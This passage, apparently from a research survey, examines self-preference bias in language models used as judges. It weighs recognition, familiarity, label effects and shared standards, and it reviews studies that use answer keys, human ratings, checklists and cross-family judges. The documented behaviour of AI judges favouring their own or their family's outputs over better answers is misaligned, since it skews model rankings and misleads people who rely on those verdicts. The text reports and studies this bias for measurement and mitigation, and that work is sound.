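The study had no human ratings to show which summaries were better, but the paired scores give some evidence of self-preference. If GPT-4 gave its own summaries an average preference score of 0.6 over GPT-3.5's, a GPT-3.5 judge with the same standards would give its own summaries 0.4, and the two scores would add up to one. For the pairs of models in the study, the sum was more than one, so on some articles both models preferred their own summaries.

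Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, to test whether recognition causes self-preference. Training on 500 articles raised their accuracy above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with it. The effect also appeared when the models were trained on one news collection and tested on the other. Before this training, GPT-3.5 already tended to prefer the summaries it recognised, with a Kendall's tau of 0.41 on one collection and 0.37 on the other.

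They tried to rule out other explanations. Judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries, giving the trained models' summaries an average score of 0.46, so better writing did not seem to justify the preference. To test whether any training would have had the same effect, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and some to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. The results for these copies fell on the same line as the rest.

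The last result fits the idea that preference follows recognition, however recognition changes, but it also fits a hidden factor that changes both. The two questions used the same pairs and the same answers, "1" or "2", so a model trained to choose its own summary in reply to one question may do the same in reply to the other. Panickssery and colleagues present their results as evidence of a causal link, not proof. They also say that their control experiments do not show that a judge prefers a particular text because it recognises that text.

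### Do judges favour familiar text?

A model could favour its own outputs because they are familiar, even if it doesn't recognise them as its own. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it, and that they favour their own text because it is predictable to them.

They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. For pairs that included an answer by the judge, they defined its bias as

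P(judge picks its own answer | people prefer it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people prefer that one)

GPT-4 agreed with people on 94.5% of the 1,960 pairs in which they preferred its answer, but on only 42.5% of the 278 pairs in which they preferred the other answer. The difference between these rates gives a bias of 0.52, the largest of the eight judges. Two small open models, Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b, also had a clear bias, while three others slightly undervalued their own answers. Some of GPT-4's gap may be reasonable, since people preferred its answer in 88% of these pairs and an unsure judge would usually be right to choose it.

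Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the six open judges they tested chose the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the more predictable one, more often than people did. Later Llama models did the same. Perplexity affected those four judges' choices in about the same way whether or not they had written one of the answers. If that holds generally, knowing whether a judge wrote an answer doesn't help predict its choice once perplexity is known.

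But the researchers could not test the perplexity explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. In the examples of GPT-4's self-preference that they examined, the answers often differed more in style than in accuracy. When asked to list blue items, for example, GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

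Newer studies suggest that familiarity explains part of the effect. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that scored text from other models, some in their own family, but never their own outputs. Text from the same family had a perplexity of about 2 for these judges, compared with about 4 for other text. After controlling for quality, length and other factors, the odds that a judge would support an answer were about 35% higher if it came from the judge's family. Also controlling for perplexity cut this to about 12%, which was still statistically significant. The researchers do not treat the drop as proof that familiarity causes the preference, because other similarities between related models could affect both.

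Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether familiarity explains self-preference, using tasks where a program can check whether an output meets a requirement. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of one means no self-preference. Among the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge, the ratio was 1.48 on coding problems and 0.94 on instruction-following tests. The coding result suggests that familiarity is not the only cause of self-preference on those problems. It is not conclusive, because a judge's own outputs may still be more predictable than the others within that quarter.

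Familiarity also does not explain some other preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compares answers in different languages and reports correlations of only about -0.3 to -0.4 between a judge's preference for an answer and its relative perplexity. When the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

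### Is recognition a guess from quality?

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that self-recognition leads to self-preference, but a model asked which of two answers it wrote may simply choose the one it rates higher. In that case, the preference would produce the apparent recognition. The researchers' check on whether training improved the summaries does not rule this out.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested self-recognition in up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. They used each model's Elo score, a rating based on people's votes in Chatbot Arena, as a rough measure of its quality. In the standard paired test, recognition accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points by which the judge outranked the other model. Accuracy was nearly perfect against much weaker models, but it fell below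 chance against stronger ones because judges claimed the better text as their own.

The researchers also asked, in almost the same words, which answer was better. In the paired tests, differences in preference accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition, depending on task type. Much of what earlier studies called recognition could therefore be a judgment of quality.

The Elo gap probably doesn't explain all of it, though. Alone, the gap explained only 23% to 34% of the variation in each judge's accuracy on a given type of task. St. Amand and colleagues also estimated each judge's accuracy against a rival with the same Elo score, and 21 of 23 judges were above chance in the standard paired test, 17 of them clearly. However, Elo averages over many kinds of question and reflects people's tastes, so a judge may still find its own text better by its own standards even when people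 rate the two models equally.

Their training experiment tests causation more directly. They trained three models to claim authorship of their own text, then had the models rank answers on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions. After one form of this training, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions.

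They then trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text as its own instead, after which it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Qwen, trained to claim the text of a larger GPT-OSS model, ranked that text 0.33 places higher. Better recognition of style would not by itself explain these shifts. So training a model to claim certain text can make it favour that text, even in a ranking task unlike the training. The redirected training covered only two models, and it doesn't show whether untrained judges favour their own text for the same reason.

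### What labels do

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a factor by giving ten models the same 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model chose 20 sentences that would work well together, and did this 30 times. The selections still differed enough between models that a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

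The same ten models then rated all 300 unlabelled selections from one to seven. Seven gave their own selections a higher average score, led by Kimi K2.6, which rated its own 1.09 points higher. But most of the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. Two models, Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model, rated their own clearly lower. After the researchers controlled for each model's selections and each judge's severity, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges whose ratings barely varied. On every criterion, at least 81% of those ratings fell on two neighbouring scores.

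Next, they took pairs of selections, one from the judge and one from another model, that the judge had scored almost equally. They labelled each selection "your own selection" or "another language model", whether or not the label was true.

| Who made the selection | Average score when labelled as the judge's own | When labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

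The label stating which model a selection came from moved scores by about 0.43 points, while the true source made no significant difference. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for selections labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but by less for selections labelled as its own.

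Chae and colleagues found a smaller effect on research proposals, where the "own" label added about 0.2 points to the overall score on a ten-point scale. The label also raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered those for feasibility, so general leniency can't fully explain its effect.

Panickssery and colleagues had seen a hint of this earlier. When they swapped the source labels on one collection of summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each favoured the summary labelled as its own. On the other collection, the swap made no clear difference.

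Real model names may affect judges differently from the label "your own". When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges the true name of every model, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.094 positions. A judge may not connect a version name with itself, whereas "your own" makes the supposed author clear. A rival could also benefit from the reputation attached to its name.

Chae and colleagues argue that their unlabelled test is evidence against familiarity as the cause of self-preference, because a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But the models wrote none of the sentences, and the researchers shuffled them. By holding the wording constant, they probably also removed most of the difference in perplexity that Wataoka and colleagues say causes self-preference. The unlabelled test shows that a shared taste in story elements is not enough to produce self-preference, but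 it provides little evidence about the effect of familiar wording.

### Telling the explanations apart

The best test on ordinary text is in Mahbub and Feng's *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), which changed the answers but not the judges. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each judge then compared its own answer with another model's. In the important cases, where the judge was wrong and the other model was right, recognising its own answer and preferring it had a correlation of 0.63.

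Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and chose the correct answer more often. Human raters found the altered answers as good as the originals, and the same changes affected the judges less when neither answer was their own.

Familiarity predicts that result too, so it is weaker evidence for recognition than it looks. A model assigns unusually high probability to its own text, and swapping in synonyms lowers that probability. Mahbub and Feng point out that detectors of machine-written text use this effect. The swaps should affect other judges less, because the original wording was less predictable to them.

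Their second change separates the explanations better. They had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. The judge's self-preference rose, as did its tendency to identify its original answer as its own. If it had relied on style or low perplexity, its self-preference should have fallen. Without the difference in style, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with.

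The table lists these results alongside those of the label and training experiments. "Recognition" here means that a judge treats a text as its own, because of either the text's style or a label attributing it to the judge.

| Change | Recognition predicts | Familiarity predicts | Shared standards predict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two words in the judge's answer | less self-preference | less self-preference | no change | less |
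| Rewrite the other answer in the judge's style | less self-preference | less self-preference | no reduction | more |
| Change only the label | scores follow the label | no change | no change | scores followed the label |
| Train the judge to claim another model's text | preference moves to that text | no clear change | no clear change | preference moved |

No single explanation fits every row. The label experiment shows that changing the supposed author can change the judgement even when the text stays the same, and the paraphrasing experiment shows that self-preference can persist when the style no longer reveals the author. But style still matters. When Mahbub and Feng attached the judge's own style of reasoning to the other model's correct answer, the three stronger judges became more likely to choose that answer and the two weaker judges became less likely to.

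On coding problems, Pombal and colleagues found a ratio of 1.88 when judges recognised their own outputs and 0.72 when they did not. Recognition might explain this difference, but so might errors about quality, because a judge that mistakes faulty code for good code may both claim the code as its own and pass it.

In most evaluations, where outputs are not labelled with their author, shared standards may be the hardest cause of self-preference to remove. A model that misreads a passage will write the wrong answer and later mark it right, even if it cannot recognise the answer as its own. Hiding the author will not prevent this, and rewording the answer will help only partly. Self-preference on the doctors' questions could have arisen in the same way, if each model used its own standard for a good medical answer both to write answers and to rank them.

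A judge can also choose its own wrong answer simply because the question is hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares self-preference with a control group on 37,448 pairs and attributes only 10.4% of the measured effect to something beyond the judges' ordinary mistakes.

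## When is a model right to prefer its own output?

A judge that usually picks its own answer may be biased, or it may write better answers. Suppose a judge and another model each answer 100 questions, and the judge prefers its own answer 70 times. If those 70 answers are better and its other 30 are worse, every verdict is right and the judge shows no bias. If its answers are better on only 50 questions, at least 20 verdicts wrongly favour the judge.

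A judge has to prefer its own answer on the questions where that answer is better, not just the right number of times overall. The table compares three hypothetical judges, each of which wrote the better answer to 70 of 100 questions.

| Judge | Picks itself when its answer is better (70 questions) | Picks itself when the other is better (30 questions) | Total | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
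| Accurate | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Guesses, picking itself 70% of the time | 49 | 21 | 70 | 42 |
| Favours itself | 70 | 20 | 90 | 20 |

The guessing judge picks itself exactly as often as it should, yet gets 42 verdicts wrong, because its errors in the two directions cancel out. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a sanity check of self-preference research from January 2026, the researchers split the excess into two parts:

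excess = (share of questions where the other answer is better × how often the judge picks itself there) − (share where its own is better × how often it rejects itself there)

This gives 0.30 × 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.30 = 0 for the guessing judge and 0.30 × 0.67 − 0 = 0.20 for the one that favours itself. Unearned wins come only from questions where the judge's own answer is worse, so researchers need to identify those questions and study them separately.

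### Questions with an answer key

A model's preference for its own output is easiest to check when the questions have known answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 500 mathematics problems (MATH500) and 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions, and wrote short programs. Each model then compared its answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. The prompts did not identify which model wrote each answer, and each model judged every pair in both orders.

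Chen and colleagues scored the judges only on questions where exactly one of the two answers was right. Across the 11 models, task accuracy correlated with judging accuracy at 0.795 for mathematics, 0.708 for knowledge and 0.899 for coding. Better models also picked their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8 on all three tasks.

This test's design produces part of the link between answering and judging skill, because one of the two answers is always the judge's own. A model that always picked its own answer would be right on every split question it had answered correctly, so its judging score would rise with its skill at the task. Tests in which judges grade only other models' answers are better evidence that good generators make good judges.

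Chen and colleagues defined two measures of self-preference on split questions:

legitimate self-preference ratio = (times the judge picks itself and is right) / (times it picks itself)

harmful self-preference propensity = (times it picks itself when only the opponent is right) / (times only the opponent is right)

When the largest Qwen2.5 model (72 billion parameters) picked its own answer on MATH500, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time.

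Both can be true because the two percentages have different denominators. Suppose that on 1,000 split questions the judge is right 965 times and the opponent 35 times. The judge picks its own answer in all 965 cases where it is right and in 30 of the 35 where it is wrong. Its legitimate ratio is 965/995, or 97%, and its harmful propensity is 30/35, or 86%. A judge that picked its own answer all 1,000 times would still have a legitimate ratio of 96.5%. A high ratio therefore mostly shows that the model is usually right on split questions, and the harmful propensity is more informative about how it judges.

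The 86% figure also rests on few cases. It is an equally weighted average over seven opponents. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer every time against the five weaker opponents, but only 53% of the time against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. The sanity-check researchers had only 20 examples of this kind for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 when they reproduced the experiment. The original paper's tables are also not fully consistent. They list this judge at 100% on both measures against the small model Phi-3.5, which is impossible for a single set of verdicts because every harmful choice should lower the legitimate ratio.

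The harmful propensity tended to rise with task accuracy, most clearly on mathematics and knowledge. The table lists six of the judges, from best to worst at judging mathematics.

| Judge | Judging accuracy, mathematics | Picks its own wrong answer: mathematics | Knowledge | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4% | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.6% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 50.2% |
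| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.2% | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 63.6% | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.9% | 29.5% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.0% | 32.7% | 30.1% | 44.4% |

Chen and colleagues interpret the trend as overconfidence. But a strong model fails mostly on problems that mislead it, and the same problems are likely to mislead it again when it judges. Preferring its own answer is also a sensible default when the other model is weak. In the example with 1,000 questions, a judge that couldn't tell which answer was right would be correct 96.5% of the time by picking its own.

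That default distorts the result much more when the two models are similarly accurate. Suppose the judge and its opponent are each right on 500 of 1,000 split questions. If the judge picks itself on 95% of the questions it got right and 53% of those it got wrong, it gives itself 740 wins when it earned only 500. Against the weak opponent, the same default produced only 30 wrong verdicts.

### Reasoning before the verdict

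In those experiments the judge had to answer with a single letter, so it could not rework the problem first. Chen and colleagues also let judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In a third version, the judges were models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, starting from the same Qwen and Llama base models. On mathematics, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote about 130 tokens of reasoning per verdict, and its long-reasoning counterpart wrote about 800. The table shows how often each judge picked its own wrong answer.

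| Judge and task | Verdict only | Ordinary reasoning | Long-reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, knowledge | 76.0% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, coding | 50.2% | 30.1% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge | 73.4% | 68.5% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, coding | 44.1% | 34.8% | 8.6% |

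Long reasoning helped most with coding and least with knowledge. This makes sense because a judge can trace through a program step by step but can't reason its way to a fact it never learned. However, the long-reasoning models are different networks and wrote their own answers, so they also made different mistakes. Comparing long reasoning with ordinary reasoning therefore isolates the effect of reasoning less well than comparing ordinary reasoning with none.

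### Whose wrong answer?

The harmful propensity also counts mistakes that a judge makes only because the question is hard. The sanity check adds a control for this. The researchers took questions where the judge's answer was worse than the opponent's, replaced it with a third model's answer that was also worse, and had the judge compare again:

surplus = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks the third model's worse answer)

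On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers 34.1%, a surplus of 20 points. (The 54.1% is an average probability, so it isn't comparable with the 86% of verdicts that Chen and colleagues counted.)

Applied to four earlier experiments covering 16 models and nine datasets, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the results lost statistical significance, and in 44% of them the judge favoured its own worse answers no more than other models'. These are some of the results, in percentage points.

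| Judge and task | Probability of picking its own worse answer | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21.4 | -3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 35.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 43.5 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 42.4 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2 | -17.8 |

The GPT-4 result comes from a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' summary experiment. GPT-4 gave other models' inferior summaries more support than its own, which is the opposite of self-preference.

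The average reduction of 89.6% in measured bias covers large differences between judges. On MATH500 the average reduction was 99%, but it was 118% for Llama 3.3 70B, which ended up with a negative surplus, and 63% for Qwen2.5-72B. Across mathematics, knowledge and coding, Qwen2.5-72B kept between 31% and 40% of its measured bias. Most of the measured bias was ordinary error, but some of the strongest judges kept a substantial preference for their own output.

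The surplus could arise because the judge and the third model made different mistakes, and the judge rated its own wrong conclusion as correct. To check this, the researchers used only third-party answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge's. Averaged over the three tasks, Qwen2.5-72B still had a surplus of about 8 points, and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B had surpluses of 12 to 13. The wording or the argument therefore affected these judges' preferences, as well as the conclusion.

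The surplus matters most for ranking systems, because errors that favour every system equally don't change the ranking. For someone using the judge to choose between two answers, the full 54-point error rate matters, because a wrong choice does the same harm whoever wrote the answer.

The sanity check also casts doubt on reasoning as a remedy. Reasoning reduced Llama 3.3 70B's surplus on knowledge questions from 23.3 to 9.7 points, but raised Qwen2.5 14B's surplus on mathematics from −2.8 to 18.4. Reasoning may make a judge better at finding mistakes in general without making it more even-handed, but that can't fully explain the increase, because Qwen also picked its own wrong answers more often when it reasoned.

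### Separating quality from bias with human ratings

Many tasks have no answer key, but people can rate the answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used such ratings to estimate how a judge would score its own answer and another model's if the two were equally good. They fitted this model to the judges' scores:

judge's score = judge's general leniency + β · human rating + γ · (1 if the answer is the judge's own, otherwise 0) + family effect + effect of the quality being rated + noise

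β measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ratings, and γ is the self-bias. In the researchers' simulated example, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives another model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65. A lenient judge doesn't count as biased in this model, because its leniency applies to everyone. The family effect keeps a preference for related models from distorting the comparison.

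Nine models answered 596 prompts, mostly questions and summarisation tasks, and then scored all 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as helpfulness and factual correctness. Three trained annotators rated each answer on the same qualities. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, especially on faithfulness to the source text.

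These biases were small, but so were the differences between models. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. A gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about the size of the self-bias, so the bias could change which of them ranks first. The results for both models held up when the researchers controlled for answer length, removed the weakest models or replaced the human ratings with scores from models in other families.

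The method is only as reliable as the human ratings it uses to measure quality. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but most scores were high, so they would often have agreed by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Noisy human ratings can make an unbiased judge look biased. Suppose a judge scores quality perfectly and its own answers are better by 0.04. If half of the variation in the human ratings is noise, the regression will estimate β at about half its true value, so it will attribute only 0.02 of the advantage to quality and report the other 0.02 as self-bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and also warn that the method can wrongly report self-bias when the judge has a taste that people don't share.

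One proposed correction is to subtract the estimated bias from a judge's scores for new answers. This requires the new answers to resemble those used to estimate the bias, and the estimates varied between tasks. For example, most judges showed more self-bias on open-ended questions than on summaries.

### Checklists

In rubric grading, a judge checks an answer against a list of criteria and marks each as met or not, which might leave less room for bias than a broader question. Pombal and colleagues tested 12 judges on criteria that a program can verify, such as the instruction "no commas" or tests that a piece of code must pass. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of one means no self-preference. They also used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written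 by people.

| Judge | Accuracy on coding criteria | Ratio: coding | Instructions | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.15 | 1.47 (not significant) | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 5.97 | 1.30 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.78 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.34 | 1.12 (not significant) | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.03 (not significant) | 1.08 | 1.10 |

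GPT-5's verdicts on the coding criteria were 97% accurate, even though its ratio was 20. The ratio can be very large when a judge makes few mistakes about other models. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own has a ratio of 20. If it fails a tenth of the tests, wrongly passing 20% of those failures adds two percentage points to its score. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains when they control for the difficulty of each item and the quality of the judge. But even on the same problem, a strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot than a weak one's.

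Judges showed much less self-preference when they used checklists than when they compared two answers directly, and about as much as when they gave a single overall score. The researchers suggest that judges can identify their own answers more easily in a direct comparison. More reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on the instruction criteria.

On HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of five models did, which could change its rank among leading models. The bias was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. It was also stronger on negative criteria, which deduct points if an answer does something wrong.

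### Comparing equally good answers

Another approach is to compare only responses of about the same quality. In an experiment published in April 2026, Yang, Hu and colleagues had 20 models respond to 100 general instructions (*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*). They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every response from 0 to 10, and treated two responses as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. As a check, three experts sorted 1,000 responses, chosen to be hard to tell apart in quality, into groups of equal quality. The experts' groups agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs.

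Each model then judged pairs of equal responses in both orders. Its bias was the share of pairs in which it picked its own response both times, minus a baseline from pairs of other models' responses:

bias = P(picks its own in both orders) − P(picks a designated response by another model in both orders)

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the largest positive bias, 0.307 (0.741 minus 0.434), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest negative one, −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three showed no clear bias. Some of these values mean little because the model was a poor judge. Seven of the 20 picked the better response less than 80% of the time even when the two scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Among the other 13, six had a bias above 0.08 and four had a bias below −0.08. Models that wrote better responses were not reliably more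 or less biased.

Yang and colleagues say the baseline removes general preferences for length or style, but as they define it, it does so only in part. It counts each pair of outside responses twice, once with each response as the designated one. The baseline is therefore about half the rate at which the judge keeps its choice when the order changes, and it can't exceed 0.5. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them could pick its own in 80% of equal pairs without recognising its own text, and would have a bias of at least 0.30. The measure corrects for judges whose choices change with the order, but it still counts a general preference as self-preference when the judge's own writing fits that preference.

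To reduce the bias, the researchers had judges choose the better response separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority. This makes it harder for one attractive feature to decide the verdict. The method reduced the bias of four highly biased models by 31.5% on average, and the judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better responses. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, which would leave it at about 0.09. Given the overall average, the reductions for the other three must have averaged less than 20%. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before an overall verdict did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes increased it slightly.

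### When there is no answer key

On subjective tasks, all of these methods replace the answer key with the judgments of human or model raters. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human raters, Yang and colleagues used two models, and Pombal and colleagues used a majority of five. The sanity-check researchers used a majority of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) for general instructions and translation, and GPT-5 for summaries. Calling a self-preference "wrong" on these tasks therefore means that it differs from the chosen raters' judgments.

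The choice of raters can decide whether a judge's preference for its own output seems justified. Suppose a judge writes bulleted lists and prefers them. Its preference for its own answers looks legitimate if the raters also like lists, but harmful if they prefer plain paragraphs. Agreement among model raters doesn't solve this, because models trained on similar data may share a taste that readers don't have.

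An average near zero can also hide strong preferences in both directions. Chae and colleagues found no significant self-preference on average in their unlabelled test with story elements, but the estimated effect varied widely between judges, with a spread of 0.41 to 0.63 points on a seven-point scale. The experiment can't show which judges were right about the stories.

Chen and colleagues argue that their findings should carry over to subjective tasks, partly because many of these contain claims that can be checked, such as a date in a persuasive essay. Researchers could test judges on errors in such claims, but the results might not hold for the rest of the essay. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on communication than on accuracy, while Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves most on factual correctness.

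None of these studies measured how divided readers are about each pair of answers. If readers split evenly, neither choice is a mistake, and only a pattern over many such pairs could reveal a bias. The three raters per answer that Spiliopoulou and colleagues used are too few to identify those pairs. Three people picked at random from evenly divided readers will all choose the same answer a quarter of the time. Even with 30 people, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points.

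## Does a judge from another model family solve the problem?

The usual remedy for self-preference is to use a judge from a different developer. No model then grades its own text, and family preference should disappear too. But this can't remove what models from different developers share, such as a preference for the way language models write or a tendency to get the same questions wrong.

### A shared taste for model-written text

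In 2025, Laurito and colleagues reported an "AI-AI bias" in how language models choose between descriptions. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) described products, research papers and films. Each model then chose between a model-written and a human-written description of the same item. The five models picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people picked them 36% of the time.

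Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to ask whether each model also had an extra preference for its own text. The choices form a table for each kind of item, with one row per writer and one column per chooser. Żatuchin treats each entry as a sum:

share choosing the model's text = overall average + appeal of this writer + this chooser's leaning towards model text + own-text premium (only where writer and chooser are the same) + noise

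The next table is an invented example with three models. Each entry is the percentage of times the chooser picked the model's text over the human one.

| Writer | Chosen by A | Chosen by B | Chosen by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 80 | 75 |
| B | 75 | 70 | 65 |
| C | 65 | 60 | 55 |

All three models pick A's text 20 points more often than C's, so A's rates of 85% for its own text and 65% for C's are not evidence of self-preference. The own-text premium is the average for the three diagonal entries, where models judge themselves, minus the average for the other six. Both averages are 70%, so the premium is zero. If each model picked its own text six points more often, the premium would be six points.

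In the real tables, the premium was 1.3 points for products, -1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. The combined estimate was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from -0.8 to 4.6. To test this estimate, Żatuchin reassigned which column counted as each writer's own in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them produced a premium at least as large. The combined test had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point premium but could easily miss one of two or three points. Even five points would be small compared with the gap of 41 to 59 points between models and people on GPT-4's product descriptions.

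The choosers always compared a model's text with a person's, never their own text with another model's, as a judge does when it ranks systems. All five models are old. Żatuchin discloses a competing interest, a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public.

A similar table from another study did show a large own-text premium, 0.148 on that study's scale. Four models in that study answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. A model's own passage repeats claims the model would already make, so the premium may reflect agreement with the content rather than a preference for the prose.

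If model families share a taste in writing, a judge from another family will have it too. This taste does the most harm when a judge compares machine writing with human writing. When a judge compares two models' writing, the effect may largely cancel out, unless one model writes more in the style that judges like.

### Family preference in direct comparisons

Awuni and colleagues separated family preference from quality in a similar way, but with judges that compared two models' answers directly. They used four open model families and measured each judge's support for a family, defined as the share of comparisons the judge awarded to that family, with ties counting as half.

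| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's average support for other families | Other judges' average support for this family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

The Qwen judge gave its own family 16 points more support than it gave the others, while the Yi judge looked neutral. But Qwen's answers were popular with every judge, unlike Yi's. Both judges gave their own family 7.6 points more support than other judges gave the same answers. Across the four families, this preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

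A judge unrelated to any of the candidates would avoid this kind of preference. The result doesn't contradict Żatuchin, whose data included only one pair of models from the same company, too few to show whether family preference exists.

### Shared mistakes

Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

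Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two models that both answer correctly also count as sharing a mistake if the answer key is wrong. Neither explanation makes the models better checks on each other.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on their mistakes. More accurate models also did so, even when they shared neither company nor architecture. The developer's name can also be misleading. One model from Google and one from Writer, another company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

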